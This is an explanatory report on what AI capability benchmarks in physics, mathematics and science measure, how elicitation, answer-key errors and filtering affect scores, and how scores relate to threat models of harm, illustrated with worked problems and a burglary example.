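# What capability benchmarks for AI measure, and how they relate to threat models

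## What is a capability benchmark, and what is a threat model?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and to compare it with other systems. Many benchmarks consist of exam-style questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry or biology. A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen, including who would cause it, the steps involved, and the obstacles at each step. Computer-security engineers use threat models to break an attacker's behaviour into parts they can examine one at a time.

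Capability benchmarks and threat models both bear on a company's decision about how to release a new AI model. Developers of the most advanced models commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict a model, and then test whether a new model has reached one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that such thresholds apply to ability, which is only the source of a risk, and leave the risk itself unmeasured. Inferring risk from ability takes several steps, most of which need evidence that no benchmark provides.

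### One physics item, from question to score

Suppose a benchmark contains 200 physics problems, and this is one of them:

> A 2.0 kg block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp 1.8 m high, then along a level floor where the coefficient of friction is 0.30. How far along the floor does it travel before it stops?

Each such question is called an item. The block reaches the floor with energy *mgh* and loses *μmg* to friction for every metre it slides, so it slides *h/μ* = 1.8/0.30 = 6.0 m. The mass cancels, and the question-writer included it to catch careless solvers. An answer to this item earns one point if its last line contains a number within 2 per cent of 6.0, and none otherwise. A system that forgets to cancel the mass writes "3.0 m" and gets no point. A system that writes "600 cm" has the physics right, but it also gets no point if the marking program compares only the numbers.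 The score is the share of points earned across all items, so a system that earns 124 points on 200 items scores 62 per cent.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Here the task is to answer short mechanics problems and the metric is the share of numbers that match. The phenomenon is harder to pin down. It might be "reasoning about physics" or it might be "recall of school mechanics", and the 62 per cent is the same whichever of them the benchmark's makers put in the title. (Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is said to measure.)

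The conditions of the test also affect the result. A language model only turns text into more text, so a test needs software around it, called the harness, to send the question, supply tools such as a calculator, keep track of earlier steps and control retries after a failure. Suppose the tester tells the model to reply with only a number, and it replies "3.0 m". The tester then lets the same model write out its working, and it arrives at 6.0. Finding the prompts, tools and effort that bring out a system's best performance is called elicitation. It can change a score substantially, even if only the number of attempts changes. A model that solves the ramp problem on half of its tries has a 50 per cent chance of earning the point with one try. With four independent tries, if one right answer is enough, its chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent.

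For this reason, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the settings, tools and computing budget in the description of the system under test. A tester can also take elicitation too far by repeatedly adjusting the prompt until the model gets these particular 200 items right, which fits the prompt to the items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends tuning on one group of items and reporting the score on another. It counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

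A capability is what a system can do when somebody has set it up and prompted it well. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines it as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, so a score is evidence of the capability rather than a direct observation of it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts capability with propensity, which is what the system tends to do. For example, a model that can solve the ramp problem may tend to offer a hint instead of the answer when a pupil brings it as homework. Another may tend to give a number without checking it.

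So a system can score zero on the item because it is unable to solve the problem, or because it could have solved it but didn't. Success is much better evidence of ability, provided the system had not seen the item and its answer in training. The same asymmetry holds when testers look for dangerous behaviour. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour they find is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm the system could do.

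### A burglar and a lock-picking guide

Suppose a town council is worried about a new lock-picking guide. A locksmith could grade the guide for accuracy, and that grade would be like a benchmark score. But the council wants to know whether thieves will rob more houses, and for that it needs a threat model.

The threat model starts with an actor, the person who would cause the harm. Here the actor is a petty thief who works alone and has no training, and the harm is the loss of household goods. To cause it, the thief has to find an empty house, get through the door, leave with the goods unseen, and sell them. Each step has an obstacle, such as the lock or a neighbour looking out of the window. A different actor would change the assessment of the same guide, because a former locksmith already knows what is in it and a teenager who will never practise gets nothing from it.

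The baseline is what the thief could do without the guide. It is above zero because he owns a crowbar and can watch videos for free. Uplift is the gain over that baseline. If thieves open 4 test doors out of 10 with what they already have, and 6 out of 10 when they also have the guide, the uplift is 2 doors in 10. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose to express uplift from an AI system as the ratio of aided to unaided performance, which is 1.5 for the doors. The ratio is infinite for somebody who could do nothing unaided, and they treat that as a separate warning flag. The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show the absolute rates. Going from 1 door in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same ratio as going from 1 door in 10 to 5 in 10, although a council would not be equally worried about the two increases.

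A baseline also changes as new tools become available. Once thieves have one guide, a second of equal quality adds little to what they can do, even if both are excellent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Unlike the guide, an AI system with access to tools can sometimes carry out a step itself, with or without a user's orders. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, as the thing to assess, rather than the model alone. If the system would act without anyone directing it, then it is the actor, and there is no unaided thief to use as a baseline. In that case, the system's propensities take the place of a thief's intentions.

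### From a score to expected damage

Estimating damage from a benchmark score requires five inferences. Each can be wrong even if the other four are right, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. From the score to ability on problems of that kind. The 200 items are a sample from a far larger set of possible mechanics problems. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates "benchmark accuracy", which concerns only the items in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the larger set. If the 200 items are a random sample, a score of 62 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way as an estimate of generalized accuracy. The evidence needed here is a representative choice of items, enough of them, and checks for contamination, the presence of items or their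 answers in the training data.

2. From ability on such problems to ability on real tasks. Nobody hands an engineer in a warehouse the coefficient of friction. She has to estimate it, notice that part of the floor is wet, and realise when her first answer cannot be right. Written items leave most of this out. To support the inference, testers need trials on whole tasks under realistic conditions, long enough for things to go wrong and for the system to recover or fail to.

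3. From ability on real tasks to help for a particular person, or to action by the system itself. A person may not know what to ask, may not recognise a bad answer, or may be unable to carry out a good one. The model may also refuse. The natural evidence is an experiment in which similar people attempt a task with the system and without it. Vaccaro and colleagues want a further condition in which the system works alone, since otherwise an experimenter cannot distinguish a person who worked with the system from one who merely passed on its output. For action by the system itself, the evidence has to come from tests in which it works through long tasks unaided, and from measurements of propensity.

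4. From help, or action, to a changed probability of harm. Help matters only if it comes at a step where attempts would otherwise fail, or if it leads to more attempts. Analysts therefore need success rates for each step and some idea of how many people would try. Incident records and past cases supply part of this. For the rest, Murray and colleagues turn to panels of experts, who estimate how likely a step is to succeed if the actor has a system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, then discuss their estimates and revise them. That is a sensible way to proceed when data are missing, but the numbers it yields are still judgments.

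5. From the probability of harm to expected damage. This takes an estimate of severity, which is easy to get for burglaries and very hard to get for events without precedent. An average can also mislead. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million and the certain loss of $10,000 have the same expected damage, and few governments would treat them alike.

The last two inferences come down to a multiplication. For harms that people cause deliberately, Murray and colleagues build their estimates from four factors:

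expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose the town has 20 thieves, and each attempts 5 burglaries a year. A thief finds an empty house 80 per cent of the time. If he finds one, he gets through the door 50 per cent of the time, and if he gets in, he gets away unseen 50 per cent of the time. For simplicity, assume he always finds a buyer. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If each successful burglary costs the household $2,000, the expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $40,000 a year.

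### When the score and the risk come apart

Suppose the guide is replaced by an AI assistant that the thieves already use, and the benchmark is a written test on how locks work. The assistant scores 55 per cent, and its next version scores 85 per cent. The new version may really know more about locks, but the thieves still get through the door only half the time. Opening a lock takes tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to put into words and comes with practice, and the thieves haven't practised enough. They could already have used a library to look up the facts that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. None of the four factors has changed, so the expected damage is still $40,000.

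If the new version had instead raised the success rate at the door from 50 to 75 per cent, an attempt would succeed with probability 0.3 and the damage would come to $60,000. The 30 points are compatible with either outcome. Only a trial with people and doors, rather than another 200 written questions, could show which one occurs.

In the opposite case, the score stays at 85. The company keeps the same model but gives it a better harness, which can post advertisements and answer buyers' messages. Any thief could already write an advertisement, so nobody has gained a skill. But selling the goods used to take most of a thief's time. With that time free, each thief attempts 10 burglaries a year instead of 5, and the expected damage doubles to $80,000. The test on locks has no item about advertisements, and adding one would make no difference because the model could already write a good advertisement.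 Murray and colleagues adopt the term "throughput uplift" for this kind of gain, in how much people do, and distinguish it from "capability uplift", a gain in what people are able to do.

The risk could also grow while the score stayed the same, because the company made the assistant free and more thieves used it, or because somebody found a way around its refusals. Even when the risk and the score move together, they need not move in proportion. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make this point about safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, noting that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. Some of the factors have nothing to do with AI. If the town switched off its street lights, and thieves got away unseen 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, the original $40,000 would become $60,000 with the same assistant and the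 same score.

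## Why are AI systems tested on science and physical-world problems?

Most of the well-known science benchmarks were created mainly to track progress in AI, rather than to assess danger. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) banned questions about weapons of mass destruction from *Humanity's Last Exam*, their collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions. A high score on that test can therefore bear on a threat model only through general scientific ability, if at all. Researchers chose science problems mostly for practical reasons, which also explain much of what the tests leave out.

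### What makes a science problem a good test item

A problem in physics or mathematics usually has one right answer, which a program can check in a fraction of a second. A business plan needs a human judge, and another judge may disagree. Fast marking matters because testers run the same items on every new model, often many times. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, reports scores averaged over at least 20 runs per model.

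Science problems also come with a scale of difficulty, because people learn science in stages over many years. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 57 problems into five levels, from easy undergraduate exercises to steps in a research paper. When the project began, OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve almost nothing beyond undergraduate level. By early 2025, the newer o3-mini solved about half of the advanced graduate problems and a few of the research ones. Readers can understand this progress without having seen the problems. But the levels reflect what people find difficult, and an AI system may not find the lowest level easiest.

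A good test question is also hard to look up, since otherwise a system could answer it from memory or with a web search. GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, even though they had full web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Web search also helps little on CritPt, a set of research problems that Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) present in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 10.6 per cent with a tool for running code, and 12.6 per cent when it could also search the web.

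Finally, researchers test models on science problems because they want help with their own work. A physicist would like an assistant that can fill in the missing steps of a derivation, so Zhu and colleagues split each problem into smaller "checkpoints" to see which parts of a project a model can already take over. The score is the same whatever the user's intent, so an assistant that scores well could help a malicious researcher as well as a well-meaning one.

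These aims conflict. The more a task resembles real research, the less likely it is that anyone knows the answer in advance, and the hardest part of research is often choosing what to work on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring easily checked answers makes tasks less open-ended. The benchmarks below balance these aims in different ways.

### Solving, predicting and handling

"Physical competence" can mean at least three things. One is the ability to solve physics problems on paper, such as how hard a waiter carrying a tray of drinks can accelerate before one spills. While he accelerates steadily at *a*, the surface of each drink tilts with slope *a/g*, so in a glass of radius *r* the liquid rises by *ra/g* at the back edge. If the glass has a radius of 3 cm and the drink stands 1 cm below the rim, it spills at *a* = *g*/3, or about 3.3 m/s².

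Predicting what will happen in a scene is a different skill from solving a written physics problem. A customer who sees a waiter come round a corner too fast may know which glass is about to tip over without knowing the formula. Carrying the tray is a third skill, because the waiter has to feel the weight shift and correct for it in time. A waiter who can predict and carry well might well fail the written problem. A language model with no camera or arms can work only from text, either the written problem or a description of the scene.

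Most of the benchmarks here test the first kind of competence, and two test the second. None measures how well a system handles objects.

### Everyday physical sense

An item on everyday physical sense might look like this:

> A table rocks because one leg is too short. What should you do?
> (a) Slide a folded napkin under that leg.
> (b) Wrap a folded napkin around that leg.

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) contains about 16,000 such pairs for training models and about 5,000 more for development and testing. Paid online workers wrote them, taking ideas from a website of do-it-yourself instructions. Each pair has a goal, a solution that works and a trick solution that doesn't, and in roughly 60 per cent of the pairs the two solutions differ by only a word or two. People got 95 per cent right, the best language model of the time got 77 per cent, and guessing would get 50 per cent.

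Bisk and colleagues suspected that text was the problem, because people rarely write down what everybody knows. They also thought it reasonable to expect that models trained on enough web text would eventually overtake people on the test. This is a weakness of PIQA as a measure of physical sense, because a model could learn from text which sentence about napkins and table legs sounds right and still be unable to see that a table is rocking.

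PhysBench adds the seeing. An item in its style would come with a video:

> The video shows a red ball and a blue ball dropped together from the same height. The red ball bounces back to half that height, and the blue ball barely leaves the floor. If both fall from twice the height, which stops bouncing first?
> (a) The red ball. (b) The blue ball. (c) Both stop together. (d) Neither stops.

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,002 four-choice questions about the properties of objects, the relationships between them, features of a scene such as its lighting, and events such as collisions. The paper tested 75 models that accept images or video. Most scored around 40 per cent, GPT-4o scored highest at 49.5, and people scored 95.9. These figures date from January 2025, several generations of models ago, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the gap.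 The kinds of error are more interesting, because the low scores had two separate causes. Models often misperceived what was in the picture, and they often lacked the relevant physical knowledge.

Chow and colleagues also looked at handling objects, using a robot system that plans its movements with a vision model. They improved the model, either by training it on their data or by giving it extra vision tools and a store of physical facts, and the robot then did better on five manipulation tasks. That is some evidence that predicting and handling are connected, although five tasks are few. A multiple-choice question about a ball still doesn't test grip, timing or the ability to correct a mistake halfway through.

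### Questions for experts

GPQA is meant to test knowledge and reasoning at the level of a doctoral student. Here is an invented item:

> A cylinder with mirrored walls contains only thermal radiation. A piston slowly doubles the volume, and no heat enters or leaves. By what factor does the temperature change?
> (a) 2^(−1) (b) 2^(−2/3) (c) 2^(−1/3) (d) It does not change.

A non-specialist who searches for "adiabatic expansion" will probably find the rule for a gas such as helium, which gives (b), but the right answer for radiation is (c). This is roughly how a question can be hard to answer with a search engine, although a good textbook also has the radiation rule, and a real test question would require applying it in a less familiar setting.

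The full GPQA set has 448 four-choice questions. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate scored 65 per cent in their own fields, or 74 per cent excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent, according to Wang and colleagues, which leaves little room to distinguish between leading models.

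Multiple choice gives away a quarter of the points and lets a solver work backwards from the options. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, only 24 per cent of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. The rest call for a short exact answer, as in this much easier invented example:

> How many distinct stereoisomers does 2,3,4-trihydroxypentanedioic acid have? Answer with a number.

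Stereoisomers have the same atoms and bonds but differ in their arrangement in space. The answer is 4. Three carbon atoms in the chain each appear to have two possible arrangements, which would give 2³ = 8 stereoisomers, but the molecule is the same from either end, so some of the eight are identical.

Phan and colleagues wanted a final exam of this closed, academic sort. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. About 14 per cent require looking at an image as well as reading text. A prize fund of $500,000 rewarded the best questions. The organisers tested each question on several leading models and kept it only if they failed. This filtering accounts for much of why the first scores were so low. GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0. Phan and colleagues caution against reading much into small changes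 in scores this close to zero.

They thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. Models improved quickly but did not get that far. *Watson & Holmes* (February 2026) still puts the top score at about 38 per cent.

Phan and colleagues think a very high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research alone.

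### Physics problems, from olympiad to research

PHYBench is closer to the ramp problem that opened this report, but its answers are formulas:

> A ball of mass *m* hangs on a light string of length *L* in a lift that accelerates upwards at *a*. Somebody pulls the ball aside until the string is horizontal, then lets go. What is the tension in the string as the ball passes its lowest point?

In the lift, gravity is in effect *g* + *a*, and the answer is 3*m*(*g* + *a*). The length cancels. A solver who works out the force needed to keep the ball on its circle but forgets the ball's weight gets 2*m*(*g* + *a*), which is wrong but clearly better than nonsense. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, devised a score with partial credit for such cases. They write each formula as a tree of symbols and operations and count how many changes turn the right tree into the one submitted. If *r*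 is that count divided by the size of the right tree, then

score = 100 if *r* = 0; 60 − 100*r* if *r* is between 0 and 0.6; otherwise 0

The right answer here has six parts: a product, a sum, and the symbols 3, *m*, *g* and *a*. One part is wrong, so *r* = 1/6 and the score is about 43. Qiu and colleagues estimate that partial credit lets 500 problems separate models as well as about 1,500 would with plain right-or-wrong marking. However, an answer with a dropped minus sign can still earn many points in this scheme, even though the same mistake can ruin a real design.

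PHYBench has 500 problems, from school level to olympiad level. The best model in the first tests, in April 2025, was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 36.9 per cent fully right. The human comparison group, 81 physics students at Peking University, scored 61.9 per cent. Fifty of the students had performed at gold-medal level in the Chinese Physics Olympiad.

The next step up is a problem from somebody's research. The following item is far easier than a real one but has the same structure:

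> Twenty identical beads sit at equal distances along a light, tightly stretched string with fixed ends. What is the ratio of the highest frequency of small sideways vibration to the lowest, to six significant figures? As a checkpoint, what is the same ratio for two beads?

The ratio of the highest frequency to the lowest is √3 for two beads and 13.3441 for twenty. Someone who treats the beads as a continuous string, whose twentieth frequency is 20 times its lowest, will answer 20 and get no credit. Zhu and colleagues deliberately choose quantities like this because results in physics are often 0, 1/2 or π, which a model could guess without solving the problem.

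A TPBench version of the question would require the ratio for any number of beads *N*, written as a short piece of computer code. A program then runs the code for several values of *N* and compares the results, so it doesn't matter how the solver arranged the algebra. Eleven of the 57 TPBench problems are at research level, meaning that each amounts to one step in a paper. TPBench does not test whether a solver can show why a question matters or organise a string of such steps, which Chung and colleagues describe as an important part of theoretical research.

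CritPt aims to test something closer to a whole small project. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, each of which took over 40 hours of expert effort on average. They compare the difficulty to that of a warm-up exercise for a junior graduate student. GPT-5 scored 5.7 per cent without tools, and no other model scored above 2 per cent. Results on the checkpoints, which are steps within a challenge, suggest why. GPT-5 got 15.3 per cent of them right when it built on its own earlier answers, and 20.0 per cent when the testers supplied the correct answer to each previous checkpoint. Early mistakes therefore spoiled some later steps, but most steps were too hard for GPT-5 even when it had the correct earlier answers.

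Late in 2025, the top score was still only 9.1 per cent, which Gemini 3 Pro Preview achieved in an independent run reported by the technology news site The Decoder. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the leaderboard on the *CritPt Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with 35.7 per cent. If the problems are still the original ones, that is about six times the first score for a model without tools, though Claude Fable 5.2 still misses nearly two thirds of the points.

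The FrontierScience benchmark has both levels and extends them to chemistry and biology. Its public part has 100 olympiad-style problems with short answers and 60 research tasks, which the scientists designed to take at least three to five hours each. The research tasks have a ten-point marking scheme instead of a single right answer, and an answer needs seven points to pass. To take an invented example, a task might give measurements of the beads on the string in which the highest frequency is 4 per cent below the calculated one, and ask for possible causes and an estimate of how much each contributes. The scheme could give a point for noticing that the string has mass too, which slows the beads down.

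GPT-5.2 scored 77 per cent on the olympiad problems and 25 per cent on the research tasks. The research tasks are more open-ended, but that may not be the only reason for the gap, because they are also longer and more specialised, and another AI model marks them. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well people do. They threw out or changed problems that OpenAI's models could already solve, so they expect the test to be somewhat unfair to those models.

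All of these are written tests. An experimental challenge in CritPt can involve designing or interpreting an experiment, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it cannot require a language model to run the equipment. FrontierScience excludes laboratory work and gives little weight to coming up with new ideas. Newer tests such as *TheoPhysEval* (2026) relax some of the limits on how a system works by letting AI agents work on their own, but the problems are still theoretical.

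### Mathematics, and the short life of FrontierMath Tier 4

Mathematics has no equipment to leave out, and its answers are the easiest of all to check. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems, up to research level, from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Over 70 mathematicians worked on it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). The answers are usually long, as in this invented example:

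> How many ways are there to cover a strip 2 squares high and 100 squares long with dominoes that each cover 2 squares?

The answer for a strip of length 100 is 573,147,844,013,817,084,101. Nobody will guess that by luck, and a computer can check it against the key at once. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by one of the problem-writers, says the benchmark could be so large because answers had to be exact numbers of about 20 digits or more. But a correct number does not prove that the solver understood why it is correct. Strips of length 1, 2, 3 and 4 have 1, 2, 3 and 5 coverings. A solver who notices that each number is the sum of the two before it can continue the pattern to 100 and get the point without proving anything.

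When FrontierMath was introduced in late 2024, the best score was 2 per cent. According to the same account, people expected the problems to remain too hard for AI systems for years. By September 2025, GPT-5 had reached 24.83 per cent, a figure from Epoch AI cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 50 per cent on the first three tiers of difficulty.

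By then Epoch AI had added a fourth tier of 50 problems, which professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that one problem can take an expert weeks. AI systems may search the web, because the problems are unpublished and a mathematician would read papers too. Epoch AI's description of the tier, quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), raised the possibility of some problems "remaining unsolved by AI for decades".

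Epoch AI reported the scores below for GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the last two in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI reported the score for GPT-6 Astra in its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| System | Tier 4 score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 48 problems, without the two public samples |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 48 problems, entered by hand on the ChatGPT website |
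| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 problems |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 48% | 48 problems, no limit on the number of model calls |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% | OpenAI's own figure, after Epoch AI had corrected the problem set |

OpenAI describes the tier as saturated, meaning that leading systems score too near the ceiling for it to distinguish between them. Four months earlier, the AI co-mathematician's score of 48 per cent was a record.

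The scores at the two ends of the table are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so earlier systems may have lost points to faulty items. But GPT-5 Pro solved only six problems. Even with an extra point for each of the 12 corrected problems, it would have had 18, less than half of the 43 that remained. The corrections therefore cannot explain most of the rise. Differences in effort also matter, since the AI co-mathematician could call its model with no limit on the number of calls.

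Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had seen some of the problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI has kept the other 20 private. According to *Thinking Machines*, the two organisations have a verbal agreement that OpenAI will not train on them. The scores of two earlier OpenAI models give no sign of an advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 50 per cent of those it didn't, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 and 55 per cent. If the models had been trained on the shared problems, they should have done better on those than on the others. These results can't settle whether GPT-6 Astra had an advantage.

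When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, its users can switch to a harder selection of items or a revised edition. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes "HLE-Diamond" and "CritPt v2 (Hard Subset)" among its nine tests. These versions keep the familiar names, but a drop in scores from one year to the next may mean only that the items changed.

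Epoch AI has also tested systems on problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, taken from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The testers therefore need no answer key, and a system can no longer earn the point just by spotting a pattern. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent).

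## How are the questions, answer keys and human baselines checked?

The Erdős conjectures need no answer key, because a program can check every step of a proof. Most of the other benchmarks described so far depend on a key that a person wrote and may have got wrong. For example, the block on the ramp slides 6.0 m, but if the question-writer had forgotten to cancel the mass, the key would give 3.0 m. A system that made the same mistake would then get the point instead of one that solved the problem correctly, and the scores alone would not reveal the error.

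Benchmark makers try to catch such errors before release. For two of the best-known benchmarks, later audits found many that they had missed.

### Writers and second experts

The first safeguard is to have experts write the questions. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam also had to supply a detailed solution, their name and their institution, so that reviewers could follow the reasoning and knew whom to ask. But someone who reads a solution can easily make the same mistake, so it is safer to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the answer key.

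David Rein and colleagues, who made GPQA, had two experts in the field check each question. The first answered it and suggested improvements, the question's writer revised it, and the second answered the new version.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this check can help. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong key. Each expert agrees with the key 70 per cent of the time on a sound question, and 10 per cent of the time on a question with a wrong key, either by a lucky guess or because they share the writer's misconception. If the makers keep only the questions on which both experts agree with the key, they keep 95 × 0.7² ≈ 47 sound questions and 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 bad ones. Wrong keys fall from 1 question in 20 to about 1 in 900. This assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently, which would be false if they had both learned from the same faulty textbook.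 The check also discards about half of the sound questions, probably the hardest half.

GPQA Diamond roughly follows this rule, but the full GPQA set is less strict. Experts disagreed with the full set's answer key 26 per cent of the time, not counting their clear mistakes. Those cases must be a mix of faulty questions and questions that were too hard for the second expert, but the figures don't show how many there were of each.

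### Skilled outsiders with a search engine

After the experts, three skilled people from other fields attempted each GPQA question, with access to the web but not to AI assistants. They scored 34 per cent. If they guessed at random among the four options whenever they couldn't find the answer, they found it about 12 per cent of the time, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34.

The outsiders' low scores are good evidence that the questions are hard to look up. They do not show whether the answer keys are right, because outsiders would also do badly on a question with a wrong key. GPQA Diamond therefore also requires the experts to succeed.

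To remove searchable questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues picked out those that an AI model could answer with web search but not without it, inspected them by hand, and cut the ones whose answers were easy to find. This is much cheaper than paying three people to spend half an hour on each question, but it depends on how well models could search at the time.

### Why filtering against models concentrates wrong keys

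Unlike GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam also required that leading models fail each question before any human reviewed it. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers and contributors narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, and 2,500 of them became the public exam.

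The filter keeps the exam hard, but it removes many sound questions and almost none with wrong answer keys. When a model correctly answers a question that has a wrong key, its answer doesn't match the key, so the filter records a failure and keeps the question.

Suppose again that 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the models solve 60 per cent of the 95 sound ones. The filter keeps 38 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so wrong keys make up 5/43 of what is left, or about 12 per cent. If the models solve 90 per cent of the sound questions, only 9.5 of those remain on average, and the share of wrong keys rises to 5/14.5, or about 34 per cent. In general, if a fraction *w* of the submitted keys is wrong and the models solve a fraction *s* of the sound questions, then

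share of wrong keys after filtering = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*))

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows *w* for a real benchmark. The formula also assumes that a model never matches a wrong key. If it sometimes does, the share is a little lower. But the direction of the effect is clear, and the effect gets stronger as models improve, because fewer sound questions remain alongside the bad ones.

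Human review after the filter can undo some of this. If reviewers catch half of the wrong keys and reject no sound questions, the 12 per cent falls to about 6 and the 34 per cent to about 21. Each question in Humanity's Last Exam had one to three reviews in a first round, and then organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions. But first-round reviewers did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is often too little time to find a mistake in a question that is supposed to need graduate-level expertise.

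The rewards may have made flawed questions more common. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. A question that the models solved earned nothing. Someone who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may unknowingly stop at an ambiguous or wrong version.

Filtering also makes the first published scores hard to interpret. A model that solves a question on one try in three has a two in three chance of failing it during filtering, and may then solve it in the actual test. The *Nature* version gives this kind of luck as the reason models score above zero on questions selected to defeat them.

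### Marking the answers, and keeping them secret

A correct key is still of little use if the marking is unreliable. Humanity's Last Exam uses another AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to compare each answer with the key, so that 3/4 and 0.75 both count. The model could also match 600 cm with 6.0 m, which a simple comparison of numbers would miss. But it may make mistakes, so the usual check is to have people re-mark a sample of the answers and count the disagreements.

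An ordinary program marks the answers in FrontierMath. The AI system submits a few lines of Python code that return its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets one point or none. Epoch AI lets the system run code while it works and gives it up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A system that never submits an answer gets no point, even if it found the right one. Programs don't misread answers as a person or a model might, but they can have bugs, and Epoch AI has had to allow for faults in the marking scripts as well as in the answer keys.

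Both benchmarks keep some questions private. Humanity's Last Exam has a separate private set for checking whether models have become too well adapted to the public one. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems. Keeping the rest private makes their answers less likely to turn up in training data, but it also stops most outsiders from checking them. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, could audit Humanity's Last Exam because the public set includes the answers.

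### What the audits found

While testing its tools on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse noticed that some of the official answers looked wrong. It then used one of its research agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only questions in those fields. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the published literature supported about 50 per cent of the answers and directly contradicted about 30 per cent, while the remaining 20 per cent depended on interpretation. A forum post that quotes FutureHouse's own account, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), gives the contradicted share as 29 per cent, plus or minus 3.7 points.

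One of the disputed questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, but people have only ever made five atoms of it, it would probably be a solid, and published figures for the noble gases on Earth don't include it.

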